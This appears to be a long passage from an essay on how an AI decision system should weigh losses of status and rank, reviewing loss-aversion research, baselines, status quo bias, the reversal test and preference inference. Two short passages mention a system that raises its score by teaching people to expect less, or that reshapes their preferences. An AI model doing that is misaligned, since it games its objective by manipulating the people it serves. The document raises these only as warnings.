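Some psychologists doubt that losses generally weigh more than gains. Gal and Rucker (2017) concluded in *The Loss of Loss Aversion* that current evidence does not show that losses have more impact than gains on balance, and called for more attention to context. Simonson and Kivetz (2018) replied in *Bringing (Contingent) Loss Aversion Down to Earth* that this conclusion was overstated but thought the broader message worthwhile. Mrkva and colleagues (2020) published large studies in which people appeared loss averse even over a few euros.

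Zeif and Yechiam (2022), in *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses*, traced much of that result to how the questions were designed. In one task, people could accept or reject an even chance of winning $100 or losing $10, then the same bet with losses of $25, $50 and $100. No loss was larger than the gain, so the task could detect strong loss aversion but could hardly detect people giving gains more weight than losses. People who chose their cut-offs at random would have an average λ of 3.47. Rejecting the bet also leaves things as they are, so inertia looks like loss aversion too.

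Zeif and Yechiam then offered losses both above and below the gain, in random order. About half of the participants accepted an even bet to win or lose $6, as expected if λ were 1. Across five studies with 2,001 people, loss aversion was absent for small sums, barely visible at around $40 (λ = 1.16) and clearer at $100 (λ = 1.54). A reasonable guess is that λ is higher still for something as important as a child's school, but this extrapolates from a $100 bet.

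Who takes part in these experiments affects the results as much as the stakes do. In *Looming Large or Seeming Small*, Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024) offered a representative sample of Americans an even chance of winning $10 or losing $12. The bet loses money on average, yet 60% took it, compared with 28% of students at the University of Pittsburgh. Economists asked to predict the results were nearly right about the students but expected only 30% of the general public to accept.

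Chapman and colleagues then estimated λ for each person with a longer series of questions. In their three representative surveys, between 47% and 57% of people were loss tolerant (λ below 1). A general taste for gambling doesn't explain this, because most of the public turned down risky bets with no possible loss. An earlier survey of the general population had reported a median λ of 2.38, but none of its 56 lotteries lost money on average, so it had little chance of finding anyone loss tolerant.

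A designer who used language models to stand in for the public would get yet another answer. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports estimates of λ, based on individual models' choices, that range from 0.88 for gpt-4o-mini to 1.585 for llama-4-maverick. The models treated gains and losses differently when rating them, but not much differently when choosing between them. If the city used simulated residents, its decision could therefore depend on whether it asked them to rate the options or pick one.

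### Losing income

Bets of a few dollars are weak evidence about how lasting losses affect people. In *Money, Well-Being, and Loss Aversion* (2013), Boyce, Wood and colleagues followed 28,723 people in Germany and 20,570 in Britain for several years, comparing each year's change in household income with the change in well-being. They used the logarithm of income, because an extra £1,000 matters less to a rich household, and controlled for changes in employment, health and family.

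In Germany, multiplying income by about 2.7 was associated with a rise of 0.09 points in life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10, and dividing it by the same amount was associated with a fall of 0.20 points. The fall is about twice the size of the rise, in line with the experiments on choice.

The ratio isn't constant, though. In the researchers' model, any fall in income lowers life satisfaction by a fixed amount of about 0.025 points, plus an amount that grows with the size of the fall. A 10% cut then lowers it by about 0.04 points in total, while the rise that would reverse the cut adds only 0.01, so λ is more than 4. If status works the same way, a system that reshuffles people slightly every year would do more harm than one that makes a single large change. But these effects are tiny, and the fixed amount is less certain than the amount that grows with the fall.

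In Britain, where the survey measured symptoms of psychological distress, falls in income were associated with more distress, and rises made no significant difference. Dividing the effect of falls by an effect close to zero would give a very large λ that means very little.

Whole countries show a similar pattern. Jan-Emmanuel De Neve and colleagues reported in 2018 that people's well-being was more than twice as sensitive to negative economic growth as to positive growth. They used data from over 150 countries, including 2.3 million respondents in the United States.

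Both studies measure how people felt after a loss, which makes them more useful than bets for judging harm, but neither isolates the effect of losing status. A household whose income falls usually drops in the ranking, but it also has less to spend, and the German data can't separate the two. If a recession cut everyone's income by the same proportion, nobody's rank would change, so the unhappiness would have to come from lower spending, fear of unemployment or something else.

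### Losing rank

Most experiments on status itself examine what people do before they lose it. Yong, Pettit and Spataro (2010), in *Holding your place*, found that people would pay more and work harder to keep their status in a group than to gain status. People who risked losing status also put more resources into protecting it, even when this hurt the group and reduced their own earnings.

That is good evidence of loss aversion in choices about status, but it doesn't show how people feel a month after a demotion. The neglect of the group is a separate harm, which a system can count directly without raising λ. If surgeons who fear for their ranking stop training junior colleagues, the system should count the harm to those colleagues at its ordinary value.

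Someone who fears a fall may also be right that they will lose more than the place itself. Pettit, Sivanathan and colleagues (2013), in *Rising stars and sinking ships*, held final rank constant and found that observers gave higher status to people, products and institutions that had climbed to it than to those that had dropped to it. A school that falls to second place would then have less prestige than one that rises to second. But this comparison includes no school that stayed in second, so the penalty for falling could be larger or smaller than the bonus for rising. If the two are equal, they cancel when two schools swap places, and λ stays at 1.

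People may also care far more about last place than about any other. Kuziemko, Buell and colleagues (2013), in *Last-Place Aversion*, put 84 people into groups of six and randomly gave each member a different sum, from $1.75 to $3.00. Everyone could see the ranking. Each then chose between a certain 13 cents and a gamble worth about the same on average, with a 75% chance of winning 50 cents and a 25% chance of losing a dollar. The person in last place, who could escape it by winning, was 13 percentage points more likely to gamble than those in the top four places. The person in fifth place was no more likely to gamble than those four.

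In another game, six players held from $1 to $6, a dollar apart, and each had to give an extra $2 to one of two other players. Most had to choose between the person just above them and the person just below, and helping the person below meant dropping a place. Players in the top half still gave to the poorer person more than 80% of the time, but those in second-to-last place did so less than 60% of the time. When the researchers repeated the game with eight players, those just below the middle showed no such reluctance, so it came from being near the bottom rather than from being in the lower half.

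A survey of low-wage workers had a similar result. Support for raising the American minimum wage, then $7.25 an hour, was generally above 80% but significantly lower among people earning up to a dollar more than the minimum. They may have disliked the idea of joining the lowest-paid group, but they may also have feared for their jobs.

These findings don't measure λ. The gamblers in last place wanted to rise and the players just above them wanted not to fall, as one would expect if last place were simply much worse than the place above it. Suppose fourth place out of four is worth 0, third place 2, second 2.5 and first 3. When the bottom two swap, one gains 2 and the other loses 2, so the total stays the same. A strong dislike of last place therefore gives a system no reason to keep the same person there. But if the designer raises λ to account for that dislike, the system will protect the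 person in third place from being overtaken by the person in fourth.

People also hesitate to overturn rankings that don't include them. In *Rank reversal aversion inhibits redistribution across societies* (2017), Xie and colleagues found that participants were less willing to approve a transfer from a richer person to a poorer one if it would put the poorer person ahead. Since the participants didn't lose any rank themselves, their reluctance reflects their sense of what is proper, not the pain of losing rank. Dworkin would call this an external preference. It might help to predict whether voters will accept a policy, but it can't justify multiplying the richer person's loss by 2.

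### Whether λ measures harm or a mistake

Economists distinguish between decision utility, the weight an outcome has in someone's choice, and experienced utility, how good or bad the outcome is when it happens. If people judge their future feelings accurately, the two match. A λ of 2 in choices would then mean that a loss really is twice as bad as an equal gain is good, and a system that ignored this would undercount the harm it does.

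The opposing view is that people overestimate how much a loss will hurt. *Loss aversion is an affective forecasting error* (Kermer et al., 2006) gives evidence for this. Participants expected losses in a gambling task to affect them more than equal gains, but when they gambled, the losses hurt less than they had predicted. They hadn't foreseen how readily they would explain a loss away or stop thinking about it. On this view, a system that uses λ = 2 copies a mistake that its users would regret if they understood it.

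Boyce and colleagues present their income results as a reply to the laboratory finding, since the people they studied had suffered real losses. Both findings could easily be true. People can easily dismiss the loss of a few dollars in a laboratory, but a household that has lost a fifth of its income is reminded of it whenever the rent is due. A school's loss of its lead seems to fall somewhere between the two, since nobody has to pay for it each month but people are reminded of it when the league table comes out every year.

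How a loss feels also depends on where a person starts. According to Mellers (2021), pain exceeds pleasure when the reference point is positive, and the reverse is true when it is negative. If being ahead is a positive reference point and being behind is a negative one, Hill's families would feel their loss strongly, but Ward's would also feel their gain strongly. The λ for the swap could then be close to 1, even though Hill's families would truthfully report a λ of 2 if asked about their own gains and losses.

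Reck and Seibold (2026), in *The Welfare Economics of Reference Dependence*, work out what follows if nobody can settle whether people's concern with a reference point is a bias. They apply this to German workers, who treat the official retirement age as a reference point. Suppose the official age rises from 65 to 66. Someone who was going to stop at 66 anyway no longer feels that they have worked a year too long. If that feeling was a real harm, its disappearance is a benefit, even though the worker retires on the same day. If the feeling only distorted people's choices, raising the age is worth doing only if it leads them to retire at a better time.

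Reck and Seibold find that small increases in the official retirement age improve welfare, while paying people to postpone retirement has ambiguous effects. In a 2021 draft, they make the stronger general claim that lowering the reference point usually improves welfare if it has no harmful side effects, whereas the effect of a price change depends heavily on whether one regards loss aversion as a bias.

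A designer can borrow the method by scoring each option twice, once with λ = 1 and once with the λ that people's choices imply. If the same option wins both times, the dispute about bias doesn't affect that decision. The result about reference points needs more care in an AI system, because the easiest way to lower people's reference points is to teach them to expect less. A system that raised its score by persuading Hill's families that their school was never very good would be manipulating them.

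### How long the extra pain lasts

Even if losses do hurt more than gains help, the extra pain may fade. Boyce and colleagues compared each year with the one before, so their ratio of 2 describes the first year or so after a change. They suggest that society might be better off with small, stable rises in income, even if long-term growth is somewhat lower. That would follow if the extra pain of a loss were permanent, but it is much less clear if people get over the loss in two years and would have kept the extra income from growth for twenty.

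Suppose a loss hurts twice as much as an equal gain pleases in the first year, and the excess then halves every year while the ordinary part of both stays the same. Over ten years, the loss costs 12 units for every 10 the gain provides. A λ of 2 on the day of the change is a λ of 1.2 over the decade. In general, if a fraction r of the excess remains each year,

extra cost over time = (λ − 1) × yearly loss × 1 / (1 − r)

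Fading can change the decision about the grant. With a permanent λ of 2.9, Ward scores 13.3 a year and Hill wins with 14. If the excess halves every year, it takes only 11.4 points off Ward's total, so over ten years Ward scores about 179 and Hill 140. The rate of fading is invented, but Ward would still win if the excess faded much more slowly.

Status may fade more slowly than income. *Happiness adaptation to income and to status in an individual panel* (Di Tella, Haisken-De New and MacCulloch, 2010) followed people in Germany and measured status by the prestige of their jobs. People got used to a change in income within about four years, but the study could not show that they got used to a change in status. This supports counting esteem for as long as someone has it or lacks it. A permanent λ above 1 would be justified only if losing status kept hurting more than gaining it pleased, which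 the study doesn't show.

### Choosing a value

Given this evidence, λ = 1 is the sensible default, and anyone who proposes a higher value should have to show that the people who lost felt worse for it. The best evidence would come from people who started at the same rank and then moved up or down by the same number of places for reasons outside their control, such as a lottery. Researchers would ask about their well-being after six months, a year and three years. Willingness to pay isn't enough, because researchers can't use it to distinguish a real harm from a mistaken forecast of harm. A list of bets in which nobody can appear loss tolerant isn't enough either.

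| Kind of loss | λ to use | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| A small sum, or a place in a ranking that soon resets | 1 | No extra weight at any time |
| A large fall in household income | About 2 | The first year, then measure again |
| Esteem or rank | 1, then repeat the decision with 2 | In the repeat, the first year, with the excess fading after that |
| Falling into last place | 1, but give last place a low value of its own | As long as someone is there |

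The extra weight should apply only to the person who suffers the loss, not to onlookers who dislike seeing the order change or to preferences that the earlier filter has already removed. If a family enjoyed looking down on Ward, the system shouldn't count that pleasure after all, at double weight, just because the family calls its end a loss.

Giving each person their own λ would be unfair, even though people differ so much. Chapman and colleagues found loss tolerance to be especially common among people with low incomes and little education, so a system that took λ from people's choices between bets would protect a professor from losses more carefully than a cleaner, who is probably less able to absorb them. It would also reward people for exaggerating how much they dislike losses. Age is no better a guide, because Gupta and Mukherjee, in *A Meta-analysis of Age-related effect on Loss Aversion*,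 found only a few studies, and their results changed substantially depending on whether they treated age as a number or as a set of groups.

It is fairer to set one λ for each kind of loss and apply it to everyone who suffers that loss. If some people are harmed more because they are poor or ill, the system should record the larger harm as a loss of their own welfare, where others can check it.

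## Choosing the baseline for gains and losses

If λ = 1, a system reaches the same decision whichever baseline it uses, because moving the baseline changes every option's score by the same amount. If λ is higher, the choice of baseline can change the decision. Using the present, the obvious baseline, makes a system protect whatever hierarchy it starts with.

### Why the starting point wins

The two people in the earlier example of envy and pride, here called Ann and Ben, have own welfare of 60 and 40, but they could have 50 each. Envy was stronger than pride in that example, so the gap of 20 lowered their combined score by 4 points. Equality therefore brings a status benefit of 4. Without a loss weight, equality scores 100 and inequality 96.

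Now suppose the system counts from the present and multiplies losses of own welfare by 2, leaving the status benefit at its ordinary weight.

from 60 and 40 to 50 each: 10 − (2 × 10) + 4 = −6

from 50 each to 60 and 40: 10 − (2 × 10) − 4 = −14

The system rejects both moves, so it keeps Ann ahead if she starts ahead and keeps the two equal if they start equal. Making one move and then the other would return both people to where they began, yet the two moves together score −20. The system could choose equality from an unequal start only if λ were below 1.4.

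Smaller steps don't help. Moving 5 points from Ann to Ben halves the gap and scores −3, while moving 5 points the other way scores −7. The scores would be the same if they had started at 80 and 20. The system rates both a slightly smaller gap and a slightly larger one as worse than the existing gap, whatever its size.

In these scores, the extra pain of losing lasts as long as the benefit of equality. Suppose instead that the pain subtracts 10 only once, while the benefit adds 4 every year. Ann's ordinary loss and Ben's ordinary gain still cancel, so levelling breaks even after 2.5 years. If the extra pain starts at 10 and halves each year, levelling breaks even in the fifth year.

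Some evidence suggests that status benefits recur. *Happiness Adaptation to Income and to Status in an Individual Panel* (Di Tella, Haisken-De New and MacCulloch, 2007), an early version of the German study of job prestige, compares typical differences between people in prestige and income, measured in standard deviations. In the first year, one standard deviation of prestige was worth about half a standard deviation of income. Averaged over five years, it was worth nearly three, because people got used to the income. But the effect of losing prestige would presumably last too, so a designer can't treat Ann's loss of status as temporary and Ben's gain as permanent.

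### Preferring what one already has

People's own choices also favour the status quo. In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) gave 486 students questions such as how to invest an inheritance. Some students read that they had inherited cash and could choose among four investments. Others read that much of the money was already in one of the four, and that switching would cost almost nothing. Students chose an option more often when it was the existing one.

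Samuelson and Zeckhauser illustrate the status quo bias by extrapolating from their results that if two candidates would tie when neither held office, one of them would win by 59% to 41% as the incumbent. The bias was weaker when people had a strong preference and stronger when there were more options. Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of the questions and found the bias in three, but not in the other, a choice of car colour.

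*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a survey of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with much more reliable service than the other. About 60% of each group preferred the combination of price and reliability they already had, and fewer than 6% wanted what the other group had. An AI system that saw only that most customers were content could conclude that both groups had the right service.

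A cost-benefit test compares what the winners would pay for a change with what the losers would demand to accept it. A gap between selling and buying prices, like the one in the mug experiment, can reverse the result. Suppose a tenant would pay a law firm £5,000 a year for its corner office. A partner who already has the office would demand £7,000 to leave, so the test favours the partner. If the tenant already has the office, the partner would pay only £3,000 to get it, so the test favours the tenant.

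Xiao and colleagues cite an example from car insurance. When drivers in Pennsylvania could get cheaper insurance by giving up part of their right to sue, 75% kept the full right. In New Jersey, where drivers had to pay more to get the full right, only 20% bought it. A government that followed the majority would have kept a different rule in each state. Some drivers may have ignored the form, which would show inertia rather than a preference.

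Preferring the status quo can be reasonable, because switching can be expensive, people may know less about the alternatives, and they can grow fond of what they have. Bostrom and Ord therefore use "status quo bias" only for an inappropriate preference for the status quo. They argue that fondness doesn't justify this preference in an ethical judgement. A designer should consider people's attachment to their positions when weighing the effects of a change, but shouldn't share that attachment.

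### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord propose detecting status quo bias by asking people who think increasing a quantity would be bad whether reducing it would be good. Anyone who thinks both changes would be bad should explain why the present amount is better than anything near it. Few amounts can be better than all their neighbours, so it would be a coincidence if society had already settled on one of them. Bostrom and Ord's main example is intelligence. Many people think making everyone cleverer would be harmful, but hardly any want to make everyone less clever.

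The quantity could also be Hill's four-point lead over Ward. A councillor who objects to narrowing it to two points should say whether six would be better. If so, the councillor favours hierarchy, which is debatable but isn't status-quo bias. If not, the councillor needs a reason to think four is right. The loss-weighted sum fails this test because it rejects small changes in either direction to almost any gap, and those gaps can't all be best.

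The test is less of a challenge to people who defend equality, because they can explain why a move away from equal shares in either direction is worse: it creates a gap. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge this limit in a footnote. The test also requires a quantity that can vary continuously, so it applies to the size of Hill's lead but not to which school should be ahead.

Someone might pass the simple test by saying that change itself is disruptive or risky. Bostrom and Ord designed the double reversal test for such cases. They imagine that a poison in the water supply threatens to lower everyone's intelligence, and that a safe treatment would permanently raise it by the same amount. Surely people should take the treatment. Years later the poison begins to disappear, so intelligence will rise above its original level. Adding more poison to stop this would be absurd. Without more poison, people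 end up where the treatment alone would have taken them, which suggests that the treatment would have been good even if there had never been any poison.

A similar story works for schools. Suppose damp is about to ruin Ward's classrooms and reduce its benefit to pupils from 4 points to 2. The city builds a library worth 2 points, which keeps Hill's lead at four. When the damp later dries out, Ward rises to 6. Hardly anyone would lock the library to restore Hill's lead, so it is difficult to argue that narrowing the lead was harmful in itself. (Whether the library was worth its cost is another matter.)

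The double test is less convincing when one person's gain is another's loss. Suppose Ann has 60 points and Ben has 40, and a river is about to change course and move farmland worth 10 points from Ben to Ann. A permanent transfer of 10 points from Ann to Ben would keep them at 60 and 40. If the river later returned to its old course, continuing the transfer would leave them with 50 each. Many people would end the transfer at that point because the reason for it has gone, and they need not be biased to think so.

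### Reasons to leave a hierarchy alone

A defender of the present hierarchy can still argue that changing it would cost too much. Bostrom and Ord accept this argument in some cases. If a treatment could make everyone four inches taller, the cost of new clothes, buildings and vehicles might be a good reason not to use it, since nobody would gain much. But a transition cost usually arises once, while the benefits can last for decades. The need to retrain staff after a hospital changes its ranks is a reason to make the change carefully, and perhaps to avoid changing the ranks every year.

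Risk alone does not justify favouring the present, because a change may also turn out better than expected. Risk favours the present only if the possible harms, weighted by their probabilities, are larger than the possible benefits. That could be true of a reform that nobody could undo. A city that doubts its forecasts for Hill and Ward could spend part of the grant first and check the results.

Legitimate expectations are a stronger reason. Suppose a family paid an extra £40,000 for a house near Hill because the city had promised to keep the school's special funding for ten years. Breaking that promise would be unfair to the family who relied on it, even if the funding was a mistake. This justifies compensating them or delaying the change until the promise expires, but not keeping Hill ahead forever. Some expectations also aren't legitimate. White Texans in the 1940s may have expected the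 state law school to remain white, but that gave them no claim against Sweatt.

### When other people know what they had

*Reference Points and Redistributive Preferences* (Charité, Fisman and Kuziemko, 2015) tests whether people protect other people's starting points. A published version by Charité, Fisman and colleagues (2022) pools ten sessions with 2,352 participants. Each participant read that a coin toss had given one stranger $5 and another $15, and could then move money between them. Some participants read that the strangers already knew these amounts, while others read that they would learn only their final amounts. The strangers would never find out that somebody else had changed the amounts, and participants gained nothing either way.

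In the sessions that began with this task, participants removed on average 93% of the difference when the strangers didn't know their starting amounts and 77% when they did. Most people either made the amounts equal or moved nothing. Across all sessions, about 12% moved nothing when the strangers didn't know and 25% when they did.

Neither a general bias towards the present nor respect for property can easily explain this result, because the present was the same in both conditions. The strangers might have taken the initial amount as a promise, so in one session participants read that the strangers had been warned it could change. The effect in that session was somewhat smaller and less certain, but didn't disappear. Charité and colleagues conclude that participants were trying to spare the richer stranger a loss.

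The 2015 version also suggested that participants were projecting their own loss aversion onto others. The 2022 version doesn't support this, since participants who seemed more loss averse didn't show a larger effect. In another part of the study, participants set tax rates 1.2 to 1.7 percentage points lower for someone whose lucky pay rise came five years ago than for someone whose rise came this year. Some participants may have been thinking of the mortgage the person could have taken out in the meantime.

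When the strangers knew what they had, participants gave the starting point some weight but still removed most of the gap. Most of the decisions were hypothetical, although the effect remained in a session where choices had a 10% chance of determining real payments. The experiment shows how people treat others' baselines, but it doesn't settle how they should treat them.

### Four possible baselines

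The choice of baseline changes the result for Ann and Ben even though the loss weight and status benefit stay the same. The table shows the score for equality minus the score for 60 and 40, with both outcomes measured from a fixed baseline. A positive number means the system prefers equality.

| Baseline | Ann and Ben's starting amounts | Equality's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Present holdings | 60 and 40 | −6 |
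| Equal shares | 50 and 50 | 14 |
| Rightful entitlement, if Ann fairly earned a lead of 10 | 55 and 45 | 4 |
| What people expected, if both expected too much | 70 and 60 | 4 |

Present holdings are easy to observe, and people often feel losses from them. But using them as the baseline can make past deprivation a reason for further deprivation. Charité and colleagues cite the economist Gunnar Myrdal's 1940s study of American race relations, in which white Southerners argued that Black people needed less because they were used to living on little. The baseline can also make social mobility look bad. If a rich child becomes a poor adult and a poor child becomes a rich one, the first person's loss may outweigh the second person's gain.

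Even so, measuring gains and losses from the present doesn't have to preserve a hierarchy permanently. Charité and colleagues point out that the pain of a loss should fade as people adjust, while attachment to an advantage may deepen the longer they have it. A planner who accounts for both effects has a reason to redistribute early.

Using equal shares as the baseline gives no advantage to whoever starts ahead, but it changes what λ means. Ben has never had 50, so he doesn't feel that having 40 is a loss of 10. Here λ gives extra weight to people with less than an equal share, which may be a good policy but needs its own justification. Some goods, such as a single top job, can't be shared equally. The nearest equivalent is an equal chance of getting the job, as in the random-choice baseline that Wojtowicz and colleagues use.

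Measuring gains and losses from what people are rightfully entitled to makes sense after theft or fraud. If Ann took 10 points from Ben, her loss from giving them back shouldn't count double. People do care how others came by what they have. In another session, Charité and colleagues' participants moved $1.81 less when the strangers had earned their amounts by answering test questions than when a coin toss had decided them. That was more than twice the effect of knowing the starting amounts. But someone has to decide what people are entitled to. A runner who wins fairly is entitled to the medal, but not to protection from faster runners next year. Hill's families have even less claim to their lead if it exists because the city paid for their laboratories.

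Notice helps because it changes what people expect. If Ann learns well in advance that she will have 50, she can adjust her plans, and the change may hurt less. In the table, both people expected more than either outcome gives them. The system therefore doubles losses for both people under either outcome, so the doubling cancels when the outcomes are compared, and only the status benefit of 4 remains.

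If the baseline is what people expect, a system could raise its score by teaching them to expect less. Taken literally, the simplest model that Reck and Seibold consider would set Germany's official retirement age as high as possible. They resist that conclusion, partly because workers may have reference points for consumption as well as leisure. Russell warns that a machine might gradually change people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy, as culture and propaganda already do for existing power structures. Designers should therefore use the expectations people held before the system started to act, and ignore any that the system created.

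For most decisions, it seems best to compare people's welfare under each outcome without a baseline, then subtract the temporary extra pain of losing what they have now. The system can consider entitlements and promises separately, to decide whether anyone deserves compensation. Ann's discomfort then counts for as long as she feels it, but it doesn't make 60 and 40 the right division.

### Reading preferences from the way things are

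A designer may reject the present as a baseline and still build a system that uses it, because some methods infer what people want from how they have arranged the world. In an example from *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019), Alice tells a robot to cross a room but forgets to mention the vase in the middle. Because Alice has been walking around the room and the vase is still intact, the robot can infer that she took care not to break it.

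For each set of preferences Alice might have, the method estimates how she would probably have behaved in the past and how likely that behaviour was to leave the room as it is now. It then chooses the preferences that make the present room most likely, after allowing for its prior assumptions about them. This worked well in small simulated worlds. The robot avoided the vase, and when it found apples in a basket near some trees, it inferred that Alice wanted apples and picked more.

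Shah and colleagues point out that the present state will very probably rank as the best possible under preferences inferred this way. A robot that followed only those preferences would often do nothing. The researchers therefore combine them with Alice's actual instructions, and note that the two will often conflict because instructions are usually requests for a change.

Inferring people's preferences from the current state of the world is sensible for vases but risky for hierarchies. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives a similar example, in which a robot can infer from a clean carpet that people chose not to walk on it. But a carpet also stays clean if a guard keeps people off. A machine that inspected the University of Texas law school when it turned Sweatt away would have found only white students, and might have inferred that everyone wanted an all-white school.

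Suppose a hierarchy has lasted 50 years, and an AI system assumes that it had a 99% chance of surviving each year if people wanted it and a 90% chance if they didn't. Its survival then multiplies the odds that people wanted it by about 117, which would raise even odds to a probability of about 99%. But if the people at the bottom had no power to change the hierarchy, its yearly chance of surviving might have been 99% whether or not they wanted it, and its survival would then be no evidence of what they wanted.

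In Shah and colleagues' experiments, when the vase was nowhere near Alice's route, the method inferred almost nothing about whether she cared about it, because she'd had no opportunity to break it. A machine with a realistic model of who could change what could likewise infer little from a hierarchy about the preferences of people who had no power to change it. The published method assumes that one person arranged everything, although Shah and colleagues suggest modelling several people with different goals. They also note that some good things, such as oxygen in the atmosphere, exist despite what people do. By the same reasoning, some bad arrangements persist even though most people would like to end them.

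Russell counts "artifacts" and "social structures" as evidence that a machine could use to learn preferences. He also expects a machine that is uncertain about people's values to avoid unnecessary changes, which is usually wise. But leaving an unfair school system alone continues the harm, so uncertainty isn't always a reason to do nothing.

Observing behaviour gives a machine more evidence of what people want. *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025) describes household agents that receive a vague instruction, such as "Prepare an apple", and use recordings of earlier behaviour to infer what the person wants. Recordings could show that one member of a household always serves the others, but not whether that person had a choice. Language models may have a related problem. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticises current methods for treating human preferences as uniform and unchanging.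 Some training methods also use an earlier model's behaviour as a baseline, called the reference policy.

A system should treat a lasting arrangement as evidence of what people want only if the people who do badly from it could have changed it. Otherwise it should ask those people what they want. Shah and colleagues similarly suggest that a robot could tell a person when her instructions conflict with its inferences, and ask her for more information.

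### The swap test

Whatever method a designer uses, they can test whether the system favours whoever is already ahead by swapping people's starting ranks and keeping everything else the same, including their skills, needs and what each has earned. If the swap changes the decision, the decision depends on who started where.

Suppose two surgeons, Ito and Marsh, both want to lead a department. Each values the position at 10 points, and patients would gain 6 points in total if Ito led instead of Marsh. The system multiplies the surgeons' losses by 2.

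| Who leads now | Score for changing the leader | Who leads afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Marsh | 6 + 10 − 20 = −4 | Marsh |
| Ito | −6 + 10 − 20 = −16 | Ito |

The system fails the test. Patients would do better with Ito, but Marsh keeps the position if he has it first. With λ = 1, Ito would lead in both cases. If patients gained 12 points from Ito's leadership instead of 6, he would lead in both cases even with λ = 2, so a loss weight doesn't always change the decision.

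If the test fails, the designer should investigate before concluding that there is a mistake. The hospital may have promised whoever holds the position a five-year term, for example. The designer can remove that promise from the example and exchange the ranks again. If Ito now leads from both starting points, the promise protected Marsh, and the hospital can decide whether it justifies that protection. If the outcome still depends on who started in the position, the designer should check for retraining costs and other effects of a change. If there are none, only the loss weight is protecting Marsh.

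Other data may also reveal a surgeon's rank. Changing the job title won't help much if the data still include Marsh's larger office and higher salary. The office and salary should change along with the rank, while evidence of each surgeon's skill should stay with that surgeon.

When the choice is between hierarchy and equality, the designer should also test an equal start. With λ = 2 and the present as the baseline, Ann ends with 60 if she starts ahead, 40 if Ben starts ahead and 50 if they start equal. If the system passed all three versions, that would show that the starting ranks don't affect its decision, but it could still be unfair in other ways. For example, if it simply added up the utilities in Russell's model, it would favour the more status-minded person from any starting point.

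## Comparing the three policies: preserve, level or ignore

Preserving ranks fails the swap test by design, because whoever starts ahead, Hill or Ward, stays ahead. Levelling and ignoring both pass. The test doesn't settle which of the three policies to choose, since there may be good reasons to protect a rank, and a policy that treats everyone alike can still do a lot of harm.

### The case for preserving ranks

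People plan their lives around their positions. A surgeon who expects to lead a department for ten years may turn down other jobs and buy a house near the hospital, and losing the post early would make those choices much less worthwhile. These plans, and the temporary extra pain of losing rank, are reasons to give people notice and compensation, but not to keep a ranking forever.

Ranks may also be useful. In *The Hidden Economy of Esteem*, Brennan and Pettit (2000) consider how a community can keep its streets clean when nobody wants the trouble of enforcing a rule against litter. They answer that approval and disapproval work as rewards and penalties because people care what others think of them, and that onlookers form these opinions without any effort.

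Esteem is scarce, in their account, because people judge one another against what is usual. A dog owner who doesn't clean up after their dog will attract contempt if most owners do, and a householder who clears the rubbish outside their gate will win admiration if few others do. If others then compete for that admiration, the usual standard rises and each has to do more to stand out. The street ends up cleaner, even though the householders may be no more admired than before.

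Competition for esteem isn't always useful. Brennan and Pettit point out that when people compete for publicity, everyone may work far harder for the same amount of esteem. Esteem can also support harmful norms, such as a duty to take revenge.

This is a better argument for having ranks than for preserving the current ones. Esteem encourages effort only if people can gain and lose it, so a hospital that guaranteed its top surgeon's place would weaken the incentive for that surgeon and for everyone below. A system also couldn't preserve esteem itself, because people can't choose whom they admire. Their opinion of someone is an involuntary response to what they think that person is like. The system can protect only the outward signs of esteem, such as titles, offices and budgets.

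In *Equality and Hierarchy*, Wolff discusses the philosopher Simone Weil, who defended hierarchy on quite different grounds. Weil thought people need hierarchy much as they need order, because revering their superiors as symbols helps them find a place in society. On this view it hardly matters who is at the top. Wolff suggests looking at what happens when a leader falls ill. The illness is a crisis if people need the leader's decisions, but only an inconvenience if all they need is a symbol.

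A system can preserve symbols of status with little harm to others. Wolff would rather let aristocrats have the front pews in church than reserve higher education for their children. Hill could likewise keep its place at the head of the city's annual parade while Ward gets the grant.

Abolishing hierarchy may also be impossible. The psychologists Jim Sidanius and Felicia Pratto claim that every society with enough surplus to support a group that doesn't work has had some groups above others, and that all attempts to change this have failed. Wolff notes that other researchers dispute the historical record and that nobody really knows what causes such hierarchies. If the claim is right, it makes sense to start with the most damaging hierarchies and watch for side effects, as Wolff recommends, but the claim gives no reason to keep any particular group on top.

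The main objection to preserving is that the starting ranks may be unjust. The policy protects Hill's lead whether it came from good teaching or from decades of unequal funding.

Defenders of preserving ranks could reply that a system should preserve only those that people can justify. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon proposes three conditions, which Wolff summarises. There must be a real need for an institution with unequal roles, the selection must be fair, and everyone must have had a genuine chance to develop the necessary skills. Wolff adds that the people in the higher roles must do them well. But if a rank meets these conditions, the system already counts its benefits as part of people's welfare, as when patients are better off because a good surgeon leads. A separate weight on preserving the order adds only protection for people who relied on a promise.

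Even a justified rank can spread beyond its purpose. People who rightly defer to an excellent doctor on medical questions may start listening more carefully to the doctor's political views and offering the doctor better seats at community events. Wolff calls this overspill and gives the more serious example of W. E. B. Du Bois, who argued that an educated "talented tenth" should lead the emancipation of black Americans, but later worried that such an elite would use its position to enrich itself.

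### Levelling down and who gains from it

In 2006 the philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift argued that, with positional goods, taking something from people at the top can help the people below even if it is given to nobody. A degree is worth less to a job applicant when others have better degrees, so if the best-educated applicants had less education, everyone else's would be worth more. Even someone who saw no value in equality, and only wanted to help the worst off, would therefore have a reason to level down.

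An abstract of *More on Positional Goods* (2004) gives fair competition as a further reason. It also accepts that inequality in one good may leave people better off overall.

This levelling benefits somebody, unlike the kind that Parfit (1997) made notorious in *Equality and Priority*. Suppose a natural disaster destroys everything that the better-off have beyond what others have, and nobody benefits. Anyone who thinks inequality is bad in itself must say that the disaster was in one way a change for the better. They must say the same about blinding everyone who can see. Parfit calls this the levelling-down objection. It doesn't apply to people who oppose inequality only when someone has treated others unfairly, or only because of its effects, since they can agree that the disaster did no good.

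The score W − αD − βG counts a smaller gap as an improvement whenever β is above zero, whatever made the gap shrink. The smaller gap helps somebody if β measures the pain of being behind, but if β reflects a belief that equality is good in itself, Parfit's objection applies.

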